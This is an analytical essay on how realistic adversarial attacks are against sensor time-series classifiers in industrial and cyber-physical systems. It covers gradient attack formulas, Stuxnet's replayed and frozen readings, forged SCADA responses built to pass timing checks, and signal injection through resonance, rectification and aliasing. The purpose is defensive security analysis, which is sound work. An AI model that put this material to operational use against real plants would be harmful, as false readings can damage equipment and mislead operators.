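# Are Adversarial Attacks on Sensor Time-Series Classifiers in Cyber-Physical Systems Realistic?

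## From sensor reading to class label, and how an attack changes it

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a water plant, a vehicle or a medical device, that computers measure and control. Many of these systems now contain a time-series classifier, a model that takes a window of sensor readings and assigns it a label, such as "normal" or "faulty". An adversarial attack changes the readings so that the model gives the wrong label. Since about 2018, researchers have built these attacks in the laboratory against models that read engine noise, heart traces, household electricity use and water levels. An attack that works on stored data may still fail in a running system, or it may change the label there without causing harm. The outcome depends on how a reading reaches the model, what else checks it, and what people and machines do with the label.

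### The path of a reading

Suppose water enters a tank with a base of one square metre at 2.0 litres a second and leaves at 1.5. The surplus of 0.5 litres a second raises the level by 0.5 millimetres a second, or 30 millimetres a minute. One sensor measures the level and two measure the flow through the inlet and outlet pipes, each reporting once a second. A classifier takes the last 60 seconds of readings, 180 numbers in all, and labels the window normal, leak or overflow risk. The two flow readings imply how fast the level should rise. A slower rise means the tank is leaking, while a high level that keeps climbing means it is about to overflow.

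A single level reading passes through several hands before it becomes part of a label, and an attacker could interfere at each of them.

| Stage | What happens to the level reading | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | The water stands at some height | The water itself, by drawing some off |
| Transducer | Pressure becomes a voltage | The voltage, with sound, light or radio waves from outside |
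| Converter | The voltage becomes a number, in fixed steps | The signal on the wire into the converter |
| PLC (programmable logic controller) | The local controller scales the number, acts on it and passes it on | The stored value or the controller's program |
| SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | The supervisory system collects readings and shows them to operators | Messages on the network between PLC and SCADA |
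| Historian and window | An archive stores the readings; software cuts out the last 60 seconds | The stored records |
| Normalisation and model | Software rescales the window; the model scores each label | The array of numbers in memory |
| Label | The top score becomes an alarm, a recommendation or a command | The alarm or command, with no need to touch the readings |

Laboratory attacks mostly start in the second-to-last row, with the array already in the researcher's hands.

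The tank's classifier can run at several levels of this chain, and the higher it runs, the more links its input crosses. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries, sorts industrial uses of AI by network level. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection. One level up, models use SCADA data to warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble, and above that, models use historian data to predict maintenance needs.

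Where the attacker changes a reading also determines which systems receive the false value. Changing a level reading before it reaches the PLC misleads the control logic as well as the classifier, whereas changing it after the PLC misleads only the monitoring side, and the plant keeps running on true values. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) place their attacker on the link between PLC and SCADA, and note that breaking into the historian or the detector's own machine would also work. Their target is an anomaly detector, which scores how far readings depart from normal and raises an alarm above a threshold, so it amounts to a classifier with two labels.

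*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) also lets the attacker feed the detector separately from the PLC. It describes an earlier study in which the attacker had no separate channel, and so had to fool the detector and harm the plant with the same false numbers. That study found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the system's future states.

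Preprocessing also affects which attacks reach the model. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, a neural network helps operators align crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's input path. A motorised mount rotates the crystal while two monitors record beam losses. Software cuts the two-channel record into sliding windows, subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and pads the front with zeros to a length of 630. The network then scores three classes, and an operator reads the curve of scores to find the right angle. Adding the same amount to every reading in a window would not change the network's input, because subtracting the mean removes it. The tank's classifier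 could not use this kind of normalisation on its level channel, because a steady rise of 30 millimetres in a sound tank and a steady rise of 12 in a leaking one would come out identical. Its designer would have to rescale by fixed constants, and a constant offset would then reach the model.

### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Write the tank's window as an array X with 60 rows, one for each second, and three columns, one for each sensor. The classifier f maps X to a label. An adversarial perturbation is an array δ of the same shape such that

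f(X + δ) ≠ f(X), with δ in Δ,

where f(X) was the correct label and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without Δ the definition is empty, since anyone who can replace every number can obtain any label. Most of the argument about realism is an argument about what belongs in Δ.

The usual constraint on δ limits the size of each change. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker may change every entry, but none by more than ε in either direction. This limit comes from work on images, where the aim was a change too small for a person to see. The other constraint limits the number of changes. The L0 measure counts altered numbers, but in a plant it makes more sense to count altered sensors. At most k columns of δ may then be nonzero, and the attacker may put any values in those columns.

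The two limits describe very different attackers. Suppose someone draws 0.3 litres a second from the tank through an unmetered tap. The level then rises 12 millimetres in a minute, but the flow readings imply 30. An attacker who can shift each level reading by at most 2 millimetres can lower the first and raise the last, which makes the reported rise at most 16 millimetres. That is 14 millimetres too few, so the attack works only if the model has learned a poor boundary between leak and normal. An attacker who fully controls the level sensor can report the full 30 millimetres. The largest change to any reading is then 18 millimetres, which a test with a small ε would not cover.

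Zizzo and colleagues explain why the second limit is preferable. An attacker who compromises a sensor controls its reading completely, and people can't easily spot false values by eye because plant data has no obvious normal appearance. But the false values must agree with the other sensors. Zizzo and colleagues also use a water level as their example, where reporting the old, constant value still sets off the alarm because it contradicts the rest of the system. In the tank, a constant level reading combined with the two flow readings would look like a leak of 0.5 litres a second, which is larger than the real leak.

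The example also shows when adversarial machine learning is relevant. An attacker who reports a clean rise of 30 millimetres produces exactly the window that a sound tank would produce, so even a perfect classifier would call it normal. The fault lies in the unprotected sensor, and retraining the classifier would not fix it. Weaknesses in the model matter when the attacker controls too few sensors to report consistent readings, or can change them only slightly. Zizzo and colleagues studied this situation with data from Secure Water Treatment, a small working plant built for experiments. To hide physical attacks from a detector that monitored 12 continuous sensors, their attacker needed to control 2.87 of them on average. When the detector also monitored on-off states, such as those of pumps, for 26 signals in all, the average rose to 3.74.

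Limits on the size of a change are still useful for a sensor whose readings an attacker can only nudge, or one that has its own range check. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) lets the attacker compromise at most B sensors and also limits how far each can be shifted, though that limit can be infinite. Counting sensors individually can understate the attacker's reach, because several sensors usually report through one PLC and an attacker who compromises it can alter all their readings. Erba and colleagues therefore test two cases, one in which the attacker picks the most useful sensors and one in which the attacker gets only the sensors connected to a single controller or substation.

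### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can read and can change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the model's internals and training data, black-box attackers know little or nothing about them, and various grey-box cases fall in between. NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong and mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. A successful white-box attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not that anyone outside the laboratory could find it.

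NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users. That holds for a model behind a public web service, where an attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs. But in a plant, each trial input might raise the alarm, so Erba and colleagues rule out queries even for their black-box attacker. They also distinguish the sensors an attacker can read from those the attacker can write to. In the tank, an attacker might be able to read all three signals on the network but falsify only one.

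The attacker also cannot change a reading once it has been sent, and each reading appears in 60 successive windows because the classifier's window slides forward one second at a time. Zizzo and colleagues point out that an attacker without a model of the process can only make each new reading look as harmless as possible when it arrives, which may make the next ones harder to hide.

All of these attacks act on a model in operation, and NIST classifies them as evasion. Poisoning acts on the training data instead. If an attacker added a month of sensor windows recorded during a leak, but labelled as normal, to the tank classifier's training archive, they would not need to alter any live readings afterwards. Poisoning requires a different kind of access and different defences.

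### From images to time series

Attacks on image classifiers were well established by 2019, when two groups applied them to time series on a large scale. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, knew of one earlier attempt, on a single simulated dataset. They ran two standard image attacks on all 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a public collection researchers use to compare classifiers.

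The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes for every point in the series whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moves every point by ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(X, Y))

Here J is the model's error on series X with label Y, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the readings. The second attack, the basic iterative method, repeats this in smaller steps and brings the result back within ε after each one. Against ResNet, a widely used network, the two attacks cut accuracy by 43.2% and 56.89% on average. The altered series also cut the accuracy of a second network, which was not used to compute them, by 38.2% and 42.8%. The attacks were less effective on short series. On one dataset of electricity demand, with 24 points per series, they needed a perturbation at least three times the standard size.

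Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that such an attack might appeal to a trader passing off Robusta coffee as the more expensive Arabica, a householder hiding which appliances are running, or a carmaker concealing an engine fault. They don't explain how any of these people would carry it out. In the engine dataset, for example, the attack adjusts each of 500 successive noise measurements separately, which would require someone to get between the microphone and the model. The standard ε of 0.1 came from the image literature, without reference to what any of the sensors could produce. The paper's real-world parallel is the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars were suspected of running their emission controls for the laboratory test. In that case the exhaust itself changed, and the sensors measured it accurately.

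Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, relaxed the assumption of full knowledge. They trained a small "student" network to imitate the target's answers, then a second network to turn any series into an adversarial version that fools the student. In the black-box case they used only the labels the target returned. They found adversarial examples on all 42 of the UCR sensor and medical datasets they chose, but the number varied widely. The black-box attack on a neural network produced 761 on one engine-noise dataset and three on another named Car. They describe the attacks as "feasible on real world devices" because the finished network needs little enough computation to run on a small portable device. This does not establish that the device could reach the sensor's signal. The black-box version also has to collect the target's labels, which might expose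 an attacker in a plant.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) extended the method to series with several channels and again succeeded on every dataset, this time 18. The method penalises the overall size of the change but does not limit how many channels it alters. For the tank, this assumes the attacker can change the readings from all three sensors.

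Recent work in this line takes much the same form. *ReLATE+* (2025) reviews the attacks and defences that followed and criticises them for requiring retraining whenever a new attack or dataset appears, but its criticism does not cover the attacker's access. *GENADA* (2026), a recent attack method, still defines its goal as the largest error within an ε-ball around the original series, and takes its datasets from the public archives. Researchers who start from the plant write their threat models differently. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists which sensors, controllers or actuators the attacker holds and what they might do there, such as adding 2 °C to a temperature or letting a flow reading drift. It assumes the attacker cannot reach the detection system.

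### A model that fails and a person who makes it fail

Calling a classifier "vulnerable to adversarial attack" can mean that some permitted change to the input changes the label, or that someone could make that change and would want to. The experiments on public archives support the first claim, but readers often take them as evidence for the second.

In the CERN study, Fink and colleagues tested whether ordinary disturbances, such as electronic noise and beam fluctuations, could mislead the network. They did not consider an attacker. They set limits based on the noise they measured in normal recordings, allowing a disturbance common to both channels of up to a tenth of each channel's standard deviation, plus a separate one of up to a fiftieth. Then they used attack software to search for the worst case within those limits. The network was right 93.9% of the time on clean data. Under attack,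 79.4% of the test windows kept their label, and 39.2% did when the researchers doubled the limits. Further training on the altered windows raised the 79.4% figure to 86.2%.

For an engineer, this result is useful evidence that the model is weak, even if nobody attacks it. The study does not estimate how often the weakness would appear in practice. The software searches for the most damaging combination of small errors across hundreds of readings, and real noise would produce such a combination only by chance. The result also does not make sabotage likely. The possible harms are a badly aligned crystal or a wasted scan, and alignment is normally done with low-intensity beams, when the operational risk is smallest.

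### Five conditions

To get from a laboratory result to the conclusion that the attack matters in a deployed system, an argument needs five further premises:

1. Access: the attacker can change the readings that the classifier receives.
2. Admissibility: the changed readings could have come from the real sensors, and they survive the real preprocessing.
3. Stealth: the checks already in place, automatic and human, do not raise an alarm in time.
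4. Consequence: the wrong label changes what the system or its operator does.
5. Choice: an attacker with this access would prefer this attack to a cheaper one.

The water thief at the tank, who takes 0.3 litres a second and wants the label to stay normal, needs all five.

The thief lacks the necessary access if they can reach only the office network and the level sensor runs by a short cable into a locked cabinet, where the PLC itself hosts the classifier. Even with a perfect perturbation, they could not add it to the sensor readings.

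Suppose they do reach the cable and use a standard attack whose perturbation shifts the level reading up and down by 2 millimetres in alternate seconds. The obstacle is now admissibility, because a swing of 4 millimetres would mean four litres entering or leaving within a second, twice what the inlet delivers. A PLC that averages ten readings at a time would also cancel the pattern before it reached the model.

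A smooth false rise avoids both problems, but it drifts from the true level by 0.3 millimetres every second. After half an hour the screen shows a level 54 centimetres too high, and anyone who looks at a gauge on the side of the tank will notice. The attack can therefore stay hidden for only a limited time, and whether that is long enough depends on how much water the thief wants.

The fourth condition depends on how the plant would have responded to a correct label. If leak labels go into a report that the maintenance crew reads once a month, a thief who needs one night gains nothing by suppressing them. The condition can also fail for an attacker who wants a false overflow warning to stop the inflow. CISA lists needless downtime from false alarms among the risks of industrial AI, and it advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. At a plant that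 follows this advice, a person has to believe the false warning before the inflow is stopped.

The condition that laboratory papers discuss least is whether an attacker would choose an adversarial attack over a simpler one. A thief who controls the level signal can use simple arithmetic to make it rise by half a millimetre a second, without knowing the classifier's internals or running an optimiser. A thief who controls the SCADA server could delete the alarm instead.

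The conditions also depend on one another, so multiplying a separate probability for each would be a mistake. An attacker with wider access can more easily make the false readings agree with the other sensors and avoid detection, but also has simpler ways to do the same damage. A subtle perturbation is most useful to an attacker with limited access, such as control of one sensor out of many, but that attacker has the most trouble making the readings agree.

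## Who has falsified sensor readings, and how they got access

Saboteurs, electricity thieves and truck drivers have fed false readings to machines. Their access determined how many readings they could change and whether they could show operators one value while the controller used another.

| Route | Readings the attacker can write | Can the controller and the monitor receive different values? |
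|---|---|---|
| Link between sensor and controller | Those of the sensors on that link | Not usually, because the controller passes on what it receives |
| Controller | Those of every sensor connected to it | Yes, if the attacker's code separates the real inputs from the values passed on |
| Link between controller and supervisory system | Everything that crosses the link | Yes, the controller keeps the true values |
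| Stored data | Any archived reading, including old ones | Yes, the controller and the live screens keep the true values |
| Ownership or use of the device | Those of the device in the person's hands | Rarely, because most tampering happens at the sensor or inside the device |

### Between the sensor and the controller

Laboratory studies often assume that the attacker has access to the link between sensor and controller. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) give their attacker this access and knowledge of the plant's dynamics and its control inputs and outputs. They used recordings from Secure Water Treatment, the test plant that Zizzo and colleagues also studied. Over four days of those recordings, researchers had carried out 36 attacks on the running plant. In one, they falsified a tank's level reading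 and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow.

Mustafa and colleagues then altered the stored attack data with a method that finds the input values that most influence a model's output and changes those first. They used the resulting 112,480 adversarial samples to train detectors, which recognised the recorded attacks with 95% accuracy. They never sent these samples to the plant, so the study does not show whether an intruder could deliver such values to a controller.

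An intruder on this link must also use the same false readings to fool the detector and harm the plant, a constraint that defeated the attacker in the earlier study Zizzo and colleagues describe. Attackers can influence some sensors from a distance with sound, light or radio waves, which removes the need to reach the cable but not this constraint.

### Inside the controller

In the most thoroughly analysed case of falsified readings, the Stuxnet malware falsified them inside controllers. It was built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. No official finding names its makers, but its size and sophistication have led researchers to believe that at least one state was involved (Gu, Formby and colleagues, 2021, *This Hacker Knows Physics*). Langner analysed the code and found two separate attacks, which falsified readings in different ways (2013, *To Kill a Centrifuge*).

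The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Malicious code sat between the controller's inputs and its normal program, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The normal program kept running on the old values, which also reached the control-room screens and any automatic alarms. Meanwhile, the malicious code closed valves, and the real pressure rose. Smaller pressure controllers, one for each group of centrifuges, could still have opened a relief valve. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers recalibrated these controllers to treat any pressure as normal.

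The later attack, introduced in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It suspended the controller's normal program, which then stopped updating the speeds held in memory. A supervisory screen that took its values from this memory would have shown the speeds from just before the attack. These frozen values looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. Langner corrects the many accounts that say this attack, too, replayed recorded values.

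Both methods suit a steady process, but the level in the tank rises by half a millimetre a second. A loop of 21 readings would repeatedly show the water climbing by 10 millimetres and then dropping back within a second. A frozen level would not match the readings from the two flow meters.

The attackers reached the controllers through the computers that engineers use to program them. Someone had to install the early version of the malware on one of these computers or bring in an infected configuration file on a USB stick. The later version could spread by itself through trusted networks and USB sticks. Neither version needed the controllers to be connected to the internet.

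Somebody submitted the early version to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 the Belarusian firm VirusBlokAda found the later version, which was much easier to recognise as malicious. Analysts found the code first and learned of the false readings by studying it. The code shows what the attackers intended, but Langner points out that the actual damage is less clear because nobody has published how many controllers were infected.

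Attackers used a much simpler method to cause a heating failure in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report for the security company Dragos, describes the attack using details from Ukraine's security service. The attackers may have got in nine months earlier through a weakness in an internet-facing router. The router, management servers and heating controllers were poorly separated, so the attackers could send commands straight to the controllers. They installed older firmware that lacked monitoring, which left the operators unable to see what was happening, and then made the controllers report false measurements. According to SecurityWeek, these measurements indicated that cold water was hot, so the system stopped heating it.

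Dragos links the attack to FrostyGoop, a program that can read and write values on devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Dragos analysts found the program among suspicious files in April 2024 and connected it to the Lviv attack after the Ukrainian agency shared its findings.

Specialists on SCADASEC, an industrial security mailing list, dispute parts of this account, according to Trout Software's *FrostyGoop Malware Report*. They argue that the controllers mainly pass on readings from heat meters and do not control the heating. They also point out that the network address found with the malware belongs to a device in Romania. Dragos reports that the attack affected more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to repair, while SCADASEC members put the figures at 324 heating units and 13 hours. The figure of 324 matches the city council's statement at the time,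 reported in UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating*. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water, and that services were quickly restored.

Both the heating company and the security service confirm the attack. The claim that false temperatures caused the outage is based on Dragos's published account, so Lviv is probably a case of falsified readings, but this is not settled.

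### Between the controller and the screen

Gu and colleagues place their attacker on the network between the PLC and the supervisory computer. They consider this reasonable because traffic there is usually unencrypted, while the supervisory computer tends to have modern defences. In their example, an operator sets a centrifuge to 25% power. The attacker orders 75% instead and sends the operator a forged response in which the speed rises steadily to 25%. Some monitoring systems check how long a device takes to respond, and a replayed recording may get this timing wrong. Gu and colleagues therefore worked out the real devices' characteristics from their network traffic, used these to forge responses, and tested the forged responses on small working systems.

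In 2000, a former employee of the contractor that installed the sewage system's controls in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, attacked the system. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and the central computer. The engineers at first looked for faults in the new installation. Police later found the radio equipment and a computer in the attacker's car.

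An attacker who can write to the historian can change what a maintenance classifier reads, or poison the training data for the next model. This access is more useful for fraud than sabotage because changing an archived value does not move a valve. The tank thief could change the archived readings to hide a leak from a model that reads them overnight, but an operator watching the live level could still notice the loss.

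### Owners, users and false satellite signals

People who own or operate a device can falsify its readings without breaking into a network. Around 2009, a utility in Puerto Rico asked federal investigators for help with electricity theft involving smart meters. The investigators concluded that former employees of the meter's manufacturer and utility staff were reprogramming meters for cash. Other customers used a strong magnet, which stopped the meter counting while the electricity stayed on. Utilities can catch such tampering by comparing the electricity they supply to an area with the total its meters record, or by inspecting the meters.

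Truck drivers have also used magnets to falsify tachographs, which record driving and rest times using pulses from a motion sensor on the gearbox. A magnet next to the sensor suppresses the pulses, so the tachograph records a rest while the truck is moving and the driver gains extra driving hours. Roadside inspectors detect this by finding the magnet or noticing journeys that don't fit the recorded times. European rules now require the tachograph to compare the sensor's data with an independent source of motion data.

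Unlike outside attackers, owners and drivers can take their time, try again and watch the result. They are also the people who would normally notice a wrong reading, so there is no human check when they falsify one. If the tank's owner paid for water according to the classifier's leak reports, the owner could tamper with the level sensor itself and nobody on the site would object.

An attacker can send false satellite-navigation signals by radio, without any contact with the receiving device. In June 2017, about twenty ships in the Black Sea received false positions that placed them at an airport on land. Crews noticed because they could see that they were at sea. Outside analysts suspected Russian transmitters, but nobody admitted responsibility. The sender needed suitable radio equipment and a signal strong enough for the receivers to accept. Every receiver in range could pick up the same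 false position. On each ship, the navigation display and any system steering by satellite would have received the same wrong value.

### Industrial incidents in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have recently gained access that would let them falsify readings, but have mostly used it for other purposes. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the farms' remote-access devices were exposed to the internet and did not require a second login factor. Much of the equipment behind them still had default passwords. The attackers corrupted firmware and deleted files, which cut communication between the farms and the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. The same day, the attackers tried to wipe the computers at a large heat and power plant, but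 security software blocked them.

A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, was also hit. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack from a wind farm's cellular router into a private mobile network managed by a grid operator. From there the attackers found a controller at the plant that still had its default password and was connected to both the supervisory system and the industrial equipment. After exploring for a week, they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. With this control they might well have been able to change readings too, but CERT Polska describes no falsified sensor data at any of these sites.

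Attackers falsified what operators saw in a US campaign. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other agencies, covers attacks since at least March 2026 on government facilities, water systems and energy companies. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to poorly configured PLCs over the internet. They copied the controllers' project files, changed or deleted parts of the logic, and manipulated data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site they left the ordinary control logic in place and added instructions that overrode the safety limits. Some victims lost money or had their operations disrupted. The agencies do not specify which displayed values were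 false or how the attackers chose them.

In a separate series of attacks on US water utilities in 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020, since updated) records that the utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers and pumping stations. Nobody replaced the lost readings with false ones.

AI tools are making intrusions like these easier. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency found that the tools made attacks faster and cheaper, but exploited no new weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief*,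 a statement from the same month, that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning concerns breaches and data theft. As reported, neither it nor the NCSC's findings involve falsified sensor readings. They are still relevant to access, because easier intrusion lets more attackers reach a controller or a supervisory network, though those attackers may not go on to target a classifier.

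### How MITRE catalogues false readings

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used or could use against industrial control systems. The catalogue has one entry for sending false data and another for the effect on the people or controllers that receive it.

The entry on false reporting messages covers forged data about the state of equipment or a process. MITRE created it in April 2026 with the same wording as its *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020). An attacker may send such messages to make a process look normal, or to invent a fault that distracts the operators from a real one. At the tank, this would mean hiding a leak or faking an overflow risk. MITRE suggests detecting forged messages by comparing a device's reports with an independent measurement, and by looking for programs that write to the archive but aren't the recognised source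 of the data.

According to MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), operators who receive false information may issue commands that damage the system, and false data in business software may lead to bad management decisions. The 2025 version of the entry gives two examples, Stuxnet and Industroyer. Industroyer, malware from a 2016 attack on Kyiv's electricity grid, could confuse operators about the state of protective equipment by sending a status code indicating that a value was out of limits.

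Cases are hard to count because similar incidents are listed under different entries. Maroochy is the only example under false reporting messages, although Stuxnet also sent false values to operators. For Lviv, MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* lists the incorrect measurements under "Modify Parameter" and the firmware change under "Loss of View". The Iranian-affiliated campaign also appears under "Loss of View", although the attackers manipulated displays. Someone who looked up only one of these entries would miss most of the relevant incidents. The definitions also don't distinguish between values the attacker copied, values the attacker invented and values an algorithm computed to mislead a model.

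### Whether anyone has used a computed perturbation

Investigators of these incidents never reported that an attacker had computed a perturbation to fool a sensor classifier. They found recorded values, frozen values, false measurements, suppressed pulses and altered displays. These findings cover about a dozen incidents and groups of incidents, so they don't establish that no such attack has ever taken place. If a full search of public records also found none, there would still be the question of how much that proves.

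Stuxnet had to deceive operators, alarm routines and pressure controllers. In Lviv, according to Dragos, the attackers had to make a heating system act on a false temperature. Neither account includes a machine-learning model that classified sensor readings. If few exposed plants rely on such a model, attackers have had few opportunities to target one, so the absence of such attacks is little evidence of whether they would succeed.

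Attackers may also have had the opportunity to use adversarial attacks but no need to. The truck drivers needed only a magnet, and the attackers in Poland needed only to stop the PLCs. In that case, the absence of known adversarial attacks would be evidence about what attackers choose, though their choices could change if defenders blocked the simpler methods.

Investigators might also fail to recognise a computed perturbation. The attack on the smaller Polish plant stopped a turbine, but the staff first blamed a contractor working there and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of the other incidents that day. The analysis took more than three months. The attackers had disabled the controller they came through, and the operators erased the PLCs' logs when they restored the machines. If the tank's classifier failed to report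 a leak, that would be less noticeable than a stopped turbine, and the engineers would probably conclude that the model had made an ordinary mistake. To discover an attack, they would need the original readings, an independent record of the water level and a reason to compare the two.

If k such attacks had taken place, and investigators had an independent chance q of recognising each one, the probability that they recognised none would be (1 − q)^k. Nobody has measured q, but if it were 10%, there would be a 59% chance that five attacks all went unrecognised, and a 12% chance that twenty did. In that case, a lack of known cases would be weak evidence against a handful of attacks but fairly good evidence against widespread use.

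The evidence is stronger where investigators have recovered the attackers' software. Langner was able to reconstruct how Stuxnet produced its false readings, which it did by replaying recorded ones. The FrostyGoop samples can read and write values on a device, and whoever runs the program supplies the values to write. That person could in principle have computed them elsewhere with a model of the target, but a false temperature that was simply too high would be enough to explain the account of the Lviv attack.

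## Changing a sensor's output from a distance with sound, light or radio waves

Signal injection means changing a sensor's output from outside with sound, light or electromagnetic waves. The saboteurs at Natanz had to get code into a controller, and the truck drivers had to reach the gearbox, but an attacker using signal injection needs no network connection and often no contact with the sensor. The injected signal acts on the transducer or the wiring around it, so the false value reaches both the controller and the classifier.

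Signal injection has worked on many kinds of sensor in the laboratory, but there is much less evidence that an attacker can use it to change each reading by a computed amount.

### How an outside signal becomes a false reading

Engineers design a sensor to respond to one physical quantity within a certain range. In a review for the NDSS 2026 security conference, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a sensor's response to anything else "out-of-band". The signal that causes it may be of the right kind but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone built for speech, or of a different kind, such as laser light that makes a microphone's membrane vibrate.

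False satellite-navigation signals don't fit this definition, because the receiver picks up the kind of signal it was built for. Heating a temperature sensor with a hairdryer doesn't fit either. *SoK*, an earlier review by Yan, Shin and colleagues from 2020, excludes that case because the sensor correctly measures the hot air around it.

Most injection attacks rely on one or more of four effects. The first is resonance. Phones, drones and wearables measure motion with microscopic moving parts, and sound at the natural frequency of such a part shakes it far harder than other sound of the same loudness. The sensor then registers the shaking as motion. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) showed that sound could make a drone crash by causing resonance in its gyroscopes, which measure rotation and help the drone stay level.

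Any wire or other conductor in a sensor can also act as an antenna. It picks up radio waves most strongly when its length is close to a quarter of the wavelength, and the resulting voltage adds to the transducer's voltage. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ordinary radio interference rarely affects microscopic motion sensors directly because their internal parts are too small.

A rapid oscillation averages to zero, so it would do little harm if amplifiers were perfectly linear. The output of a real amplifier also contains a small term proportional to the square of the input. For an injected wave A sin(ωt), that term is

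a₂A² sin²(ωt) = a₂A²/2 − (a₂A²/2) cos(2ωt).

A filter can remove the second part, which oscillates, but the first part is constant and shifts every reading by the same amount, an effect called rectification. An amplifier also produces an offset if it cuts off the peaks of a strong signal more on one side than the other.

Aliasing happens in the converter, which measures the voltage at regular intervals and records nothing in between. At a sampling rate f_s, a tone of frequency f appears at

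f_a = |f − k·f_s|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/f_s.

Suppose a motion sensor takes 100 readings a second and a 2,003 Hz tone reaches its converter. Then f/f_s is 20.03, k is 20, and the apparent frequency is 2,003 − 2,000 = 3 Hz. The tone completes 20.03 cycles between readings, but only the extra 0.03 of a cycle affects the readings. In a wrist-worn device, the result would look like three movements a second, about the rate of a runner's steps.

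Designers put a low-pass filter before the converter to remove such tones. According to EEJournal (2017), the filter protects a motion sensor only if it cuts off far below the resonant frequency. An attack on an accelerometer can therefore combine resonance, a weak filter and aliasing. Yan and colleagues describe many attacks as chains of five or fewer such steps, and point out that a designer can stop an attack by blocking any one step.

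### Disrupting a sensor and controlling it

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review for the USENIX Security conference, analyse more than 80 studies of electromagnetic attacks and defences. In their model, the voltage that reaches the converter is

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t)).

V_true is the genuine voltage and V_adv is the signal the attacker sends. The transfer function T describes how that signal changes on the way to the sensor. The change depends on factors such as the distance, the angle and the sensor's casing. The converter turns V(t) into a number, and the system's next state depends on that number and the system's previous state.

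A laboratory attack adds δ directly to the stored readings, but an attacker using radio waves can choose only V_adv. To produce a particular δ, they would have to know T well enough to work out from the desired readings which signal to send.

Jiang, Long and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt a sensor from attacks that control it. An attacker can disrupt a system just by pushing it away from its correct state. A continuous tone at roughly the right frequency can be enough, even if the attacker doesn't know when the converter takes its readings. Control means forcing the system into a chosen state, which usually requires detailed knowledge of the target, a similar device to practise on, and control over both the timing and the amplitude of the injected signal.

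Some controlling attacks need only relative timing. An attacker who injects a spoken command into a microphone must keep the sounds in order, but can start at any moment. Faking a press of a particular key on a touchscreen requires absolute timing, because the signal must arrive as the device scans that part of the screen. A perturbation for one window of sensor readings also needs absolute timing, because each change is computed for a specific reading.

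The aliasing example shows how quickly a small clock error can upset an attack's timing. If the sensor's clock runs fast by 50 parts per million, it takes 100.005 readings a second. Twenty times that is 2,000.1, so the false wave appears at 2.9 Hz instead of 3. After five seconds the wave is half a cycle out of step with the attacker's plan and lowers readings it was meant to raise.

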